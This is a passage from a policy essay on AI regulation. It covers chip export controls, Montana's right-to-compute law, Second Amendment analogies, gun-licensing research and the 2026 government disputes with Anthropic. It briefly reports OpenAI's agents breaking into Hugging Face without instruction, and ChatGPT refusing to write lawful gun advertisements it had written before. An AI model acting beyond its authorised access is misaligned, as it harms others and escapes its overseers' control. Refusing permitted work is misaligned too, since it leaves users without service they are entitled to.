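Critics suspect that some of these controls are meant to help American business. The original rules don't fit that description well, because they cost American exporters sales in a huge market. They could still have been meant to help the United States compete economically with China, since slowing Chinese AI also helps American AI companies.

The January 2026 policy looks more like trade policy. A 25% fee does nothing to reduce any danger that an H200 in China poses to Americans. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the rule puts American buyers first and that a tariff on chips at the same performance thresholds accompanied it. Chips from Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, and the government can tax them there. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler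 said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The security argument for selling is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips give less business to Huawei, and the United States keeps some influence over them. But this argument supports selling even without a fee, and it conflicts with the 2022 argument for denial. The government can't easily claim that China must not have advanced chips and also that America is safer if China buys them, unless it can explain why the H200 should be sold when other advanced chips should not.

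The Megaspeed affair also gives some support to opponents who expect companies to capture their regulators. Nvidia successfully lobbied in 2025 against a measure to give American buyers priority, and in 2026 the President personally helped its chief executive get his job back. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. These events show how much a few officials can give or withhold under a case-by-case licence, though they don't prove that anyone traded chip policy for money. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences. That would be a useful check on officials' discretion, though a blocking resolution would have to become law.

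### Countries that depend on American chips

Most countries worry instead that Washington could use access to chips as leverage over them. It has already done so in the Gulf, where it pressed Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to detach their data centres from Chinese technology in exchange for chips. Farrell saw the diffusion rule as a loose extension of that bargain to the rest of the world.

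The diffusion rule is gone, but the November 2026 rule has some of the same effects. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that they could be diverted. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that Amazon could install in the same country without one. The exemption has a security reason, since the Bureau can supervise an American company more easily. But it also favours American cloud companies over local competitors and leaves the host country more dependent on the American companies.

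Foreign buyers of American chips still depend on the United States after the purchase. A foreign data centre may need American permission to change its customers years after it paid for the hardware. The Commerce Department has also said it could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of the controls. The American government has more immediate power over hosted models, and in 2026 it reportedly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its newest ones. A July 2026 column in Business Standard argues that most of the recent trade restrictions imposed in the name of security were really mercantilism, or enriching one's own country at others' expense, but that it may be too soon to say the same of those on AI.

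A government that fears losing access has few good alternatives to American chips today. If Kessler's figure was roughly right, Huawei could barely supply China, let alone the rest of the world. American threats to withhold chips will become less effective as Chinese output grows, and each threat gives buyers another reason to look for a second supplier.

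## Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, adopted in April 2025, lets people in the state own and use computers for lawful purposes unless the state or a local government can justify stopping them. Under American export controls, by contrast, a company that wants to send advanced chips to China must first get the government's permission.

### What Montana's law requires

The central clause of Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (SB 212, 2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, networks and even analogue tools. The clause applies to permits, tests and conditions as well as outright bans.

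It is less clear whom the Act protects. The central clause mentions citizens' rights to property and free expression, while a definition mentions a computer's "owner or invitees". The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), which supports the law, takes it to cover organisations as well as individuals. On that reading, a company could use the Act to defend its data centre. But a challenger may first have to show that a rule infringes property or free expression rights, because the central clause seems to make this a condition for applying the test. The findings at the start of the Act, however, apply the test to any restriction.

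The Act doesn't define "demonstrably necessary", but the phrase most naturally means that a government needs evidence, not just a plausible fear. The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that less restrictive means couldn't achieve. Its examples are risk policies for AI in critical infrastructure, fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. Officials could add others, such as preventing an AI-designed pandemic. An earlier version from the Montana Legislature accepted only interests in "public health or safety", and dropping those words probably made restrictions for other purposes easier to justify.

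The Act also creates one duty. If an AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, its operator must write a reasonable risk-management policy, taking a recognised standard into account. The operator can write the policy after switching the system on, and the Act sets no deadline or penalty. The Act also exempts systems that answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language if their terms of use forbid unlawful content, so a chatbot that advises a power station's engineers might not need a policy.

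An earlier title of the bill included "shutdown capabilities", but lawmakers replaced them with the risk policy. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) still credits Montana with requiring a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, though the enacted law requires neither.

### New Hampshire and other states

In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon proposed a constitutional amendment, CACR 6. According to the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *CACR6 (2025) Compare Changes* (2025), the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The next sentence forbade only limits that "unreasonably burden" the right, a weaker test than Montana's. However, the amendment would have bound the legislature, whereas Montana's legislature can repeal or override its Act at any time.

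In Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, Ammon said he wrote the amendment largely in response to Biden's executive order on AI. He feared that such rules would leave "three giant companies controlling the whole space", and compared the right to compute to freedom of the press and the Second Amendment. The committee voted 17–0 against the amendment and the House killed it in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025), so it never reached the voters.

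HB 1124, an ordinary bill modelled more closely on Montana's, did better. The House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

Montana was still the only state to have enacted a right-to-compute law in spring 2026, according to Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for these laws. Ohio's bill passed a House committee in June, but the full House had not passed it as of August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) was in committee in March. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that Virginia postponed its bill until the next session.

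### Strict scrutiny and an invented licence

American courts usually presume that economic regulation is valid. A taxi company that challenges a licensing rule has to show that the rule has no rational connection to any legitimate aim, and it normally loses. Under strict scrutiny, which courts apply to some restrictions on fundamental rights, the government must instead prove that its aim is compelling, that the rule closely fits that aim, and that nothing less restrictive would work. A city that banned leaflets to keep its streets clean would fail this test, because it could fine people for dropping litter.

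*New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, describes the bill's test as strict scrutiny. Montana's law uses nearly the same wording.

Suppose a Montana state agency adopts a rule requiring a licence to run any data centre that draws more than 25 megawatts, roughly the power a cluster needs for a frontier training run. The agency may refuse a licence if it thinks someone could use the site to train a dangerous AI model. A company that wants to build a 40-megawatt site sues.

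1. The agency could first argue that the Act protects only lawful purposes, and that running an unlicensed data centre is unlawful. A court would probably reject this, because otherwise any ban would escape the Act by making the banned activity illegal.
2. The agency must then show a compelling aim. Preventing mass deaths surely counts.
3. It must show that the licence is necessary. It could cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence that frontier models can do harm, but the breach killed nobody. The company would add that a developer refused in Montana can train the same model in Idaho.
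4. The rule must fit its aim. A 40-megawatt site might store hospital records or stream films, yet it would need a licence. A developer who linked two 20-megawatt sites would not.
5. The agency must explain why reporting duties, outside audits or better security would not be enough.

The licence would probably fail at the third, fourth or fifth step. The agency could fit the licence more closely to its purpose by licensing training runs instead of buildings and by setting clear criteria for refusal, but it could do little about developers moving to Idaho. The state would have trouble proving that its licence is necessary because a state licence can't achieve much alone. This limitation supports federal action more than it supports ignoring the danger.

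If the agency's real concern were water or electricity bills, the company could point to milder rules elsewhere. California enacted seven data-centre laws in September 2026, including rules that require disclosure of water use and rules that make technology companies pay for grid upgrades, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. But California also requires land-use permits, so companies there still need advance permission.

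The Act would give the company less protection if Montana's legislature had created the licence. The Act's definition of government actions includes state laws, but one legislature can't normally bind the next with an ordinary statute. A later legislature could exempt the licence from the Act or declare that the licence passed the Act's test. The company would then have to rely on the constitution.

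### Is limiting computation limiting speech?

The First Amendment binds both state legislatures and the federal government, so it would be a stronger defence than Montana's Act. In the encryption cases, judges had to decide whether writing and publishing code was speech. A data-centre owner would have to argue that running code can be speech too.

The 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American distinguishes expressive computation from other kinds. The software in a driverless car only steers the car, while generative AI produces text, pictures and music. The artist Refik Anadol, for example, used AI to make a 24-foot-square work for New York's Museum of Modern Art. If people increasingly express themselves this way, a cap on AI computation limits what they can express.

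Supporters of hardware limits reply that such limits burden speech only incidentally. A city may cap the volume of all outdoor concerts, but not of only one kind of music. A limit on chips or electricity is like the general cap, because it applies equally to a model that writes poems and one that forecasts the weather. Courts usually judge such rules by the milder test that Judge Richey applied in Karn's case, and the hypothetical licence would have a better chance under that test.

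This reply seems right for most limits on hardware and training, since people could still write and draw with existing models. It is weaker for a ban on using a model to generate text, which would stop expression directly. Singling out a medium can also be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. A compute threshold also falls on a few large companies, but usually because of how much computing they do, not because they publish.

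A right to compute adds the most protection where the First Amendment argument fails. It could protect a data centre as property even if nobody uses it to express anything.

### Punishing conduct instead of restricting tools

Supporters think the law should punish people who do harm and not restrict their tools, because owning a powerful computer harms nobody. Steve Cobb, who suggested the New Hampshire amendment to Ammon, told Pluribus News, "We already have laws against doing bad things." Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Barkley and Chinault point out that a driver who breaks traffic laws while following Google Maps still gets a ticket.

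Barkley and Chinault also worry that advance permission burdens everyone above the threshold, including the vast majority who mean no harm. Once officials can license large systems, they can lower the threshold, and Barkley and Chinault imagine a family needing approval for its home server. They present California's SB 1047 as a step in that direction, although the bill would have let developers release models without anyone's approval. Still, their fear of a falling threshold has some basis, because training keeps getting cheaper.

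Punishing conduct works badly when nobody can repair the harm, as with an engineered pandemic. It is also difficult when AI systems act largely on their own. For example, nobody appears to have told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. A court could punish OpenAI for poor precautions, but it would have to decide which precautions a developer should have taken with a powerful tool. Writing those precautions down beforehand would at least tell developers what the law requires.

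Montana's Act makes a similar concession by requiring a risk policy for AI in critical infrastructure even if no one has been harmed. The James Madison Institute cites this requirement as proof that a right to compute isn't a hands-off approach. If so, supporters accept some advance rules for dangerous tools, and the dispute is over which tools are dangerous enough to need them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likes the Act's approach because it reverses the burden of proof. He told Pluribus News that innovators would be "innocent until proven guilty". But developers hold much of the evidence about their frontier models, and a state that has to prove the danger may need to see that evidence first. A simple duty to report test results might be allowed under Montana's Act, or even fall outside it, because reporting doesn't stop anyone from using a computer.

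### Whom the right would protect

Critics doubt that right-to-compute laws mainly benefit families with home servers. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) found that most of five right-to-compute bills followed a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. Most of the five would make it much harder for local governments to restrict AI. ALEC adopted its model four months after Montana's Act became law, so Montana didn't copy it.

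As introduced, Ohio's bill restrained state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. A company that wants to build a data centre over a town's objections would clearly benefit. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that the laws are appearing as huge companies race to build data centres. Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's Act, had also led passage of a 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency mining, another business that depends on large numbers of computers.

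Right-to-compute laws also face an objection of principle. Constitutional rights are valuable because they protect people the majority dislikes, such as flag burners, who can't expect elected politicians to defend them. A right that the legislature can withdraw by an ordinary vote gives such people little protection. Montana's examples of compelling interests are mostly things that voters would be happy to regulate, including fraud and deepfakes. Big technology companies need the protection less, because they can hire lobbyists or build in another state.

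Data-centre owners don't need a constitutional right to operate just because they are unpopular. Americans oppose a new data centre in their area by more than two to one, according to a poll cited by CBS News, but people also dislike living next to a landfill, and landfill owners don't need such a right. A hobbyist or academic who runs an open-weight model has a better claim to protection, because a broad rule could stop their work without anyone in power noticing. New Hampshire's amendment came closer to protecting such people, since it named individuals and would have bound the legislature.

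The critics' case against Montana's law is strong but incomplete. Individuals as well as companies may be able to use the Act, and it explicitly lets governments prevent or stop nuisances from data centres. A county could still act against excessive noise, but it would have more trouble banning data centres if its only reason was that residents don't want them.

### Why Montana cannot block federal control

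Montana's Act doesn't restrict the federal government. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) limits "government entity" to state and local bodies, and under another section, the Act does not override federal law.

Montana's right-to-compute law can't override federal law, because under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, including state constitutions. A chip exporter in Montana therefore needs the same federal licence as one in California. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a developer in Montana would need federal approval to release an advanced model. The state could refuse to let its officials help, because Congress can't order states to run federal programmes, but federal inspectors could probably inspect a few large data centres without them.

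Congress could also override state laws to limit AI regulation. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) praises right-to-compute laws but still calls for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A moratorium could free developers from state rules across the country, but a later Congress could repeal it.

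## The argument from gun rights and gun control

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". The New Hampshire sponsor of a right to compute mentioned it only in passing, but some gun-rights activists and technology investors think it is the best basis for a right to AI. Supporters of control point out that, despite the Second Amendment, gun dealers need licences and nobody may own a nuclear weapon.

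### The case for treating AI like guns

The boldest version is Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, an essay that the gun-rights group published in July 2026, after a 20-day suspension of access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. The group argues roughly as follows:

1. AI is dangerous and disruptive, as its critics say.
2. The internet was dangerous and disruptive too. Governments left it largely alone, and the benefits have far outweighed the harm.
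3. Disruption is often good, and where it isn't, the remedy is faster innovation.
4. Societies should therefore spread dangerous technology among many people, so that its good uses can defeat its bad ones. The Second Amendment already takes this view of weapons.
5. So people should have rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI like those they have with guns.

Defenders of free technology usually rely on the First Amendment, the established basis for arguing in court that the government must leave them alone. Open Source Defense thinks the Second Amendment fits better as technology grows more dangerous. This has some merit, because a gun-rights argument lets people admit the danger from the start, whereas those who defend a model as speech are tempted to play down what it can do. Before today's AI, Yarchive's *Crypto and the Second Amendment* made the same case for encryption, describing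 it as a weapon of war that helps people resist tyranny.

The weak point is the second step, which relies on a single example, the internet, and the internet did not give one person the means to start a pandemic. The essay also complains that regulation set nuclear power back by 50 years, but it doesn't object to governments keeping nuclear weapons out of private hands during those years.

Katherine Boyle, an investor at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues more loosely in *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025) that the freedom to use technology belongs to the same heritage as the right to bear arms. She writes that arms protect all the other rights, and that technology in general is a kind of force. She also says the Second Amendment is the only one of the 27 amendments that explicitly grants a right to a specific technology, though the First Amendment's "press" is arguably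 another.

She accepts that the Constitution doesn't codify a general right to technology, so her claim is about American culture and a court couldn't apply it. The history she cites also counts against her argument. The Defense Department bought 72% of all integrated circuits in 1965, which is an example of the state arming itself with new technology rather than citizens arming themselves against the state. Her employer invests in AI and defence companies and would gain if governments left them alone.

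Other gun-rights writers describe AI controls as a repeat of gun control. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* attacks the campaign group ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. The article argues that 3D-printed guns have already shown that governments can't hold back a technology forever by targeting the big manufacturers. But it concedes that an outlaw AI project would be about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. Its own proposals include limiting the resources an AI program can use, which is close to a cap on compute.

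### Is an AI model an "arm"?

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred nearly all civilians in Washington from having handguns. According to the National Constitution Center, the vote was 5–4, and judges had until then treated the Second Amendment almost as a dead letter. The Court held that individuals have a right to arms for self-defence, including "bearable arms" that did not exist in the eighteenth century. AmmoLand's *Where's My EMP Rifle?* (2025) relies on that passage to claim a future right to anti-robot weapons. But *Heller* lets governments ban "dangerous and unusual" weapons, which the Court has equated with weapons not in common use.

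*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) added a two-step test. The challenger must first show that the Second Amendment's text covers what he wants to do. The government must then show that its rule fits the nation's historical tradition of regulating firearms, and it can't rely only on evidence that the rule saves lives. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court relaxed the historical requirement a little. As Blocher and Buccafusco explain in *Technologies of Violence*, a modern rule now has to be consistent with the principles behind the old laws but need not copy any of them.

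A frontier model would probably fail at the first step, which is to qualify as an "arm". Its makers did not design it for fighting, and a person cannot carry the data centre it runs on. Cars and many other ordinary things can kill but are not arms. Courts can also deny protection to obvious weapons. The Fourth Circuit held that AR-15 rifles are not protected "arms", a conclusion that Thomas (2025) called surprising in his dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to review the case, *Snope v. Brown*.

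Legal scholars have made better cases for Second Amendment protection of narrower kinds of software and machines. Terzian, in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, disputes the idea that a weapon must be carried by hand to count as an arm, and argues that robotic weapons could one day qualify. *The Second Amendment and Cyber Weapons* claims protection for individuals who own military-grade hacking software, but finds that corporations have a weaker claim. If that is right, a hobbyist who owns such software has a better argument than OpenAI or Anthropic.

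If a court did accept a general model as an arm, the common-use test would give odd results. Vast numbers of people use chatbots, but nobody outside the company uses a new frontier model before its release. A government would have to ban the model before it became popular, and the company could win protection by releasing it quickly and widely. Blocher and Buccafusco note that gun makers could already do this by flooding the market with a new weapon.

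The Supreme Court seems uneasy with the test. On 2 December 2026 it heard challenges to bans in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois, on AR-15s and similar rifles. The Trump administration sided with the challengers and argued that the Constitution has long protected weapons in common use, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court weighs assault weapons bans in a major Second Amendment showdown*. Missoula Current's *Supreme Court appears split over AR-15 ban in gun rights case* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch called counting up today's guns "a difficult test" and that Chief Justice John Roberts asked what would have happened if the ban had dated from 1990.

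At the historical step, a government could cite early American city laws that limited how much gunpowder a household could store, to reduce the risk of fire. A compute threshold is similar because it also regulates large quantities of something useful to protect other people. *Heller* also left room for "conditions and qualifications on the commercial sale of arms", so even if AI were an arm, Congress might be able to require a licence to sell it.

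### Dispersed arms check the state

Legislators can protect AI whether or not the Second Amendment does, so the political argument can still hold if courts reject the constitutional one. It depends on four claims about guns, each of which would also have to be true of AI. The oldest is that armed citizens can defend themselves against their own government. *What Is Gun Control?* (Blocher and Miller, 2016) describes a theory of the right to bear arms that underlies this claim.

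*First Amendment Homesickness* (2017) argues that guns stopped being a plausible remedy once the government had atomic weapons. That goes too far, because a government can't rule a town by destroying it, and guerrillas with rifles outlasted nuclear powers in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Citizens could use AI to check the state in the same way only if they had models that the state could not switch off and that were useful against the state's much better ones. The second requirement is hard to meet. An old rifle can still kill a soldier who carries a new one, but a weak model defending a network against a far stronger attacker may achieve nothing. AI could also remove rulers' need for soldiers and police who are willing to obey, which is an older check on their power, and giving every citizen a chatbot would not restore it.

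Hosted models don't meet the first requirement either. In October 2026 ChatGPT refused to help Gennifer Hesseling, who runs a gun shop in Ohio, advertise gold-plated pistols that she could lawfully sell. It had written such advertisements for her before. Williams (2026), in *ChatGPT launches new anti-gun AI policies*, suspects that Everytown, a gun-control group, influenced the change. Everytown published recommendations for AI companies on 28 September, and OpenAI's commerce policies show an update dated the next day.

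The timing is suggestive but proves little, and the restriction may be narrower than it sounds. Townhall's *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT readily recommended a suppressor for the columnist's rifle. Still, OpenAI can change what ChatGPT will do for every customer overnight, while a gun maker cannot disable a pistol it has sold. The Second Amendment would not help Hesseling, because it restrains governments and OpenAI is a company. A government that wanted to take capabilities away from ChatGPT's users would only need to pressure OpenAI.

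A reader's comment under the Open Source Defense essay correctly argues that encryption won mostly because it was impossible to stop, and that avoiding AI regulation requires models that are equally hard to stop. The claim about checking the state therefore supports open-weight models that people run on their own machines much more than it supports a right to rent the newest model from Anthropic.

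### Good users offset bad ones

Blocher and Miller call another theory the "marketplace of violence". Armed citizens deter attackers, so more guns in good hands make everyone safer.

The evidence on guns is mostly against this argument. Many states have "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to grant a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets set criteria. Rosanna Smart, an economist at the research institute RAND, told Arnold Ventures, which funds the work, that "supportive" evidence, RAND's highest grade, links these laws to more homicides. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) recommends that states consider repealing or amending stand-your-ground laws, which let people use deadly force without first trying to retreat. These laws seem to do more harm than good overall, even though people do defend themselves with guns.

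The gun-rights argument would hold for AI only if defenders gained as much from access as attackers. This is more plausible for software than for pathogens, as is Howard's case for open models. Even with software, a hospital that installs a security patch six months late is vulnerable to attack until then.

Open Forum's *Balance of terror* compares open access to frontier AI with giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth very big guns, in the hope that the good would outshoot the bad. The comparison is unfair to most uses of AI, but it identifies a real difficulty with the most dangerous ones. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,300 people, wants to cause mass deaths, and a model makes it possible for all of them. If defenders stop 99.9% of them, about eight succeed. Good users far outnumber bad ones in this example, but that helps only if they can stop nearly every attempt.

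### Bans disarm only the law-abiding

Gun-rights supporters argue that criminals ignore gun laws, so bans leave honest people defenceless. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about AI licences. The claim holds only if lawbreakers have another source of supply.

American criminals can get guns despite gun laws, because hundreds of millions of guns are already in circulation and thieves can steal them. A criminal who wants to train a frontier model can't steal 20,000 advanced chips from people's homes, and he would also need a data centre to run them. So a ban on unlicensed frontier training would restrain criminals as well as honest companies, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

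The claim is far stronger for capabilities that already exist elsewhere. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that the American restriction on a frontier model left the underlying capability available to attackers, and that its only effect was to stop the United States from seeing how people used it. This is an opinion, but it fits what happened with encryption. A foreign state with its own chips can also ignore an American ban.

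Laws that only honest people obey can still limit what criminals can get. Most guns used in American crimes were first sold lawfully and later stolen or passed on. Stolen model weights would likewise come from a lawful developer, so security rules that developers follow could keep weights from thieves.

### Registration leads to confiscation

Gun owners fear that the government will keep lists of them. Congress forbade a federal registry of guns or gun owners in 1986, but the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives keeps the sales records of dealers that have closed. It has acknowledged holding 920,664,765 of these records, according to AmmoLand's *AI Could Turn ATF's 4473 Stockpile Into the Gun Registry Congress Banned* (2026). The bureau says it complies with the ban because it removes the search function from its scans of the records.

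AmmoLand reports on a paper in which Del Schlangen of the Firearms Research Center argues that this safeguard is obsolete. AI can read names and serial numbers from images of the forms and connect them with other records. The government would then know who bought which gun without setting up a registry. If Schlangen is right about the technology, only the law and the bureau's restraint keep the government from doing this.

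A list of owners makes confiscation easier but not inevitable. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, the police already knew who owned them, because owners had needed certificates. But American machine-gun owners have had to register since 1934, and many still legally have their guns.

The danger of a register of AI hardware depends on how small an owner it includes. Listing home computers would give a government a great deal of new power, while listing Microsoft's data centres would give it little, because it can find them from their electricity use. Some proposed chip controls would go further than any gun register. Belfield suggests chips that stop working unless they receive a signed certificate. Officials could then disable someone's hardware by withholding the certificate, without visiting the house.

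### Gun control as a model for AI

Supporters of control can find a counterpart in gun law for most of what they want.

| Rule for weapons | Counterpart in AI | Where the likeness breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Background check on a gun buyer | Identity check on a customer who rents compute or a powerful model | The AI company can go on watching the customer afterwards |
| Dealer's licence | Licence for a model provider or cloud company | America has tens of thousands of gun dealers, so a buyer refused by one can try another |
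| Serial number | Chip identifier | Copies of model weights need not carry any mark |
| Machine-gun register | Register of frontier models or the largest clusters | A model can improve after registration |
| No private nuclear weapons | Ban on private superintelligence | A bomb has no everyday use |

The machine-gun register shows that American law already treats some guns as too dangerous for ordinary sale. The same 1986 law that banned a general gun registry also stopped civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns. But the line between machine guns and other guns can be hard to defend. At the December hearing, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why an AR-15 wasn't at least as dangerous as a machine gun. Peter Patterson, representing the challengers, answered that automatic fire is the critical distinction and that machine guns are not in common use. They are uncommon partly because the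 government restricted them, so by his reasoning a ban could be legal because an earlier ban had made the guns rare.

The nuclear example refutes the absolute form of the gun-rights argument. Almost everyone who wants to decentralise dangerous technology would make an exception for hydrogen bombs, and so accepts that some things are too dangerous for private hands. The disagreement is about where frontier AI falls between a rifle and a bomb, which the example doesn't settle. A model that writes software and answers tax questions is clearly nearer the rifle, but it would be nearer the bomb if it could also guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus.

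### Where the comparison misleads both sides

Gun laws concentrate on the moment of sale, because nobody supervises an owner afterwards. A company that hosts a model, however, can log every request and refuse later ones, so a one-time permit for users would add little to what the company can already do. Continuous monitoring would do more, but it would also be more intrusive than gun control usually is, because an AI provider may hold users' conversations about their medical worries and business plans.

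Guns and AI models also differ in scale. A gunman can harm only the people within range, and only until he runs out of ammunition or somebody stops him. A model's user can run thousands of copies that attack computers on several continents at once. Some states limit how many guns a person may buy in a month, but a limit of one model per person would do almost nothing, because the user can copy that model many times. The self-defence argument is harder to apply to models for the same reason. A homeowner with a gun can stop a burglar, but she can't protect the power station that supplies her house from an attack on its computers.

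Many manufacturers make guns, and hobbyists can print parts at home, but very few companies make advanced chips. This makes AI control more practical than gun control, so the failures of gun laws are poor evidence that compute controls must fail. It also makes compute controls easier to abuse. A president who wanted to keep guns from his opponents would have to deal with thousands of sellers, whereas a few calls to chip and cloud companies might be enough to keep frontier AI from them.

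AI also has far more peaceful uses than guns. People use guns for hunting, sport and protection, but a general model can help with almost any desk work. Strict controls on AI would therefore prevent more beneficial uses, a loss that supporters of the gun-control model tend to understate. The peaceful uses also weaken the claim that AI is an arm, because most users have no thought of fighting.

### What research on gun licensing shows

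The most cautious large review is RAND's *Science of Gun Policy* (2026), whose fifth and final scheduled edition came out in January. This edition covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND has grown more confident that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. The previous edition also found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings, according to The Trace (2024).

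Other reviewers are more confident. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* finds "strong evidence" that licensing reduces both homicides and suicides with guns. In an interview with Governing, Smart described moderate evidence that two milder rules, waiting periods and background checks on private handgun sales, can reduce homicides and suicides. Gun licensing probably saves some lives, though nobody knows exactly how many.

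Little of this applies to frontier developers. A gun permit requirement can screen out people with a violent record, and the delay may give someone in a crisis time to reconsider. Developers don't train frontier models on impulse, and a licensing authority would judge a handful of large companies by their safety tests and security. Researchers have also studied gun laws by comparing 50 states, which together have thousands of shootings every year. AI has few developers and, so far, no catastrophes, so researchers can't do a similar study of AI licences.

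Customer checks for hosted models more closely resemble gun permits. If a company offered a model with unusual skill in virology only to approved laboratories, the check would keep some dangerous people from a dangerous product. The gun research makes it more plausible that such checks do some good even though determined criminals avoid them, which helps answer the claim that restrictions affect only the law-abiding. However, the research does not measure how large the benefit would be for AI.

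### Liability and safer products

Gun law also offers a warning about what can happen when makers have too much protection. Blocher and Buccafusco, law professors at Duke University, argue that lawsuits and regulators push most industries to make safer products. Children used to swallow medicines, for example, and federal law now requires bottles that are hard for them to open. (Blocher co-directs a research centre that has received grants from Everytown, among others.)

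American gun makers escape much of this pressure. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has no authority over guns, and the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most lawsuits over their criminal misuse. More than 100 people have alleged that their Sig Sauer P320 pistols fired without anyone pulling the trigger, and at least 80 people were wounded. The commission cannot recall the pistol, but it did announce a recall of more than 60,000 gun safes after a 12-year-old opened one and was killed with the gun stored inside.

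Constitutional doctrine can also discourage safety features. California required new models of semiautomatic pistol to have three such features, including a mechanism that stamps identifying marks on each cartridge case. Manufacturers mostly kept selling older models, which were exempt. After *Bruen*, a federal judge blocked the requirements. Blocher and Buccafusco call the result asymmetric because some courts readily extend protection to new weapons but expect new safety rules to resemble eighteenth-century laws.

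If courts treated AI the same way, they would protect each new capability at once, but a requirement to test for it would have to resemble a rule from 1791. Judging by California's experience, a licence that applied only to new models would give companies a reason to keep older and possibly less safe ones in service, although competition pushes AI companies to replace their products much faster than gun makers do.

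AI developers currently have no general shield against lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company had helped facilitate a mass shooting, according to Townhall. Federal law would block most comparable suits against the maker of the gun. Congress gave gun makers that protection, but neither *Heller* nor *Bruen* required it to. Supporters of a right to AI could therefore leave developers fully liable for careless design without giving up their principle. Many of them already say that the law should punish harm instead of restricting tools, and a liability shield would remove one of the main ways to punish harm.

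## The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and Anthropic in 2026

Congress has never passed a law requiring licenses for frontier models, but in 2026 the Trump administration twice used older national-security laws against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow two military uses of Claude. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models.

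### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The best public record of the first dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin quotes e-mails between the two sides. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual promises, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

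In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and allow the Pentagon and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The administration also proposed terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys as it sees fit, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. Those terms were still a proposal in the summer.

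Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that a clause permitting only lawful uses could still allow kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible and existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies have bought phone-location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such records into a profile of almost everyone. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing. A better model would resolve his concern about reliability but make the surveillance problem more serious.

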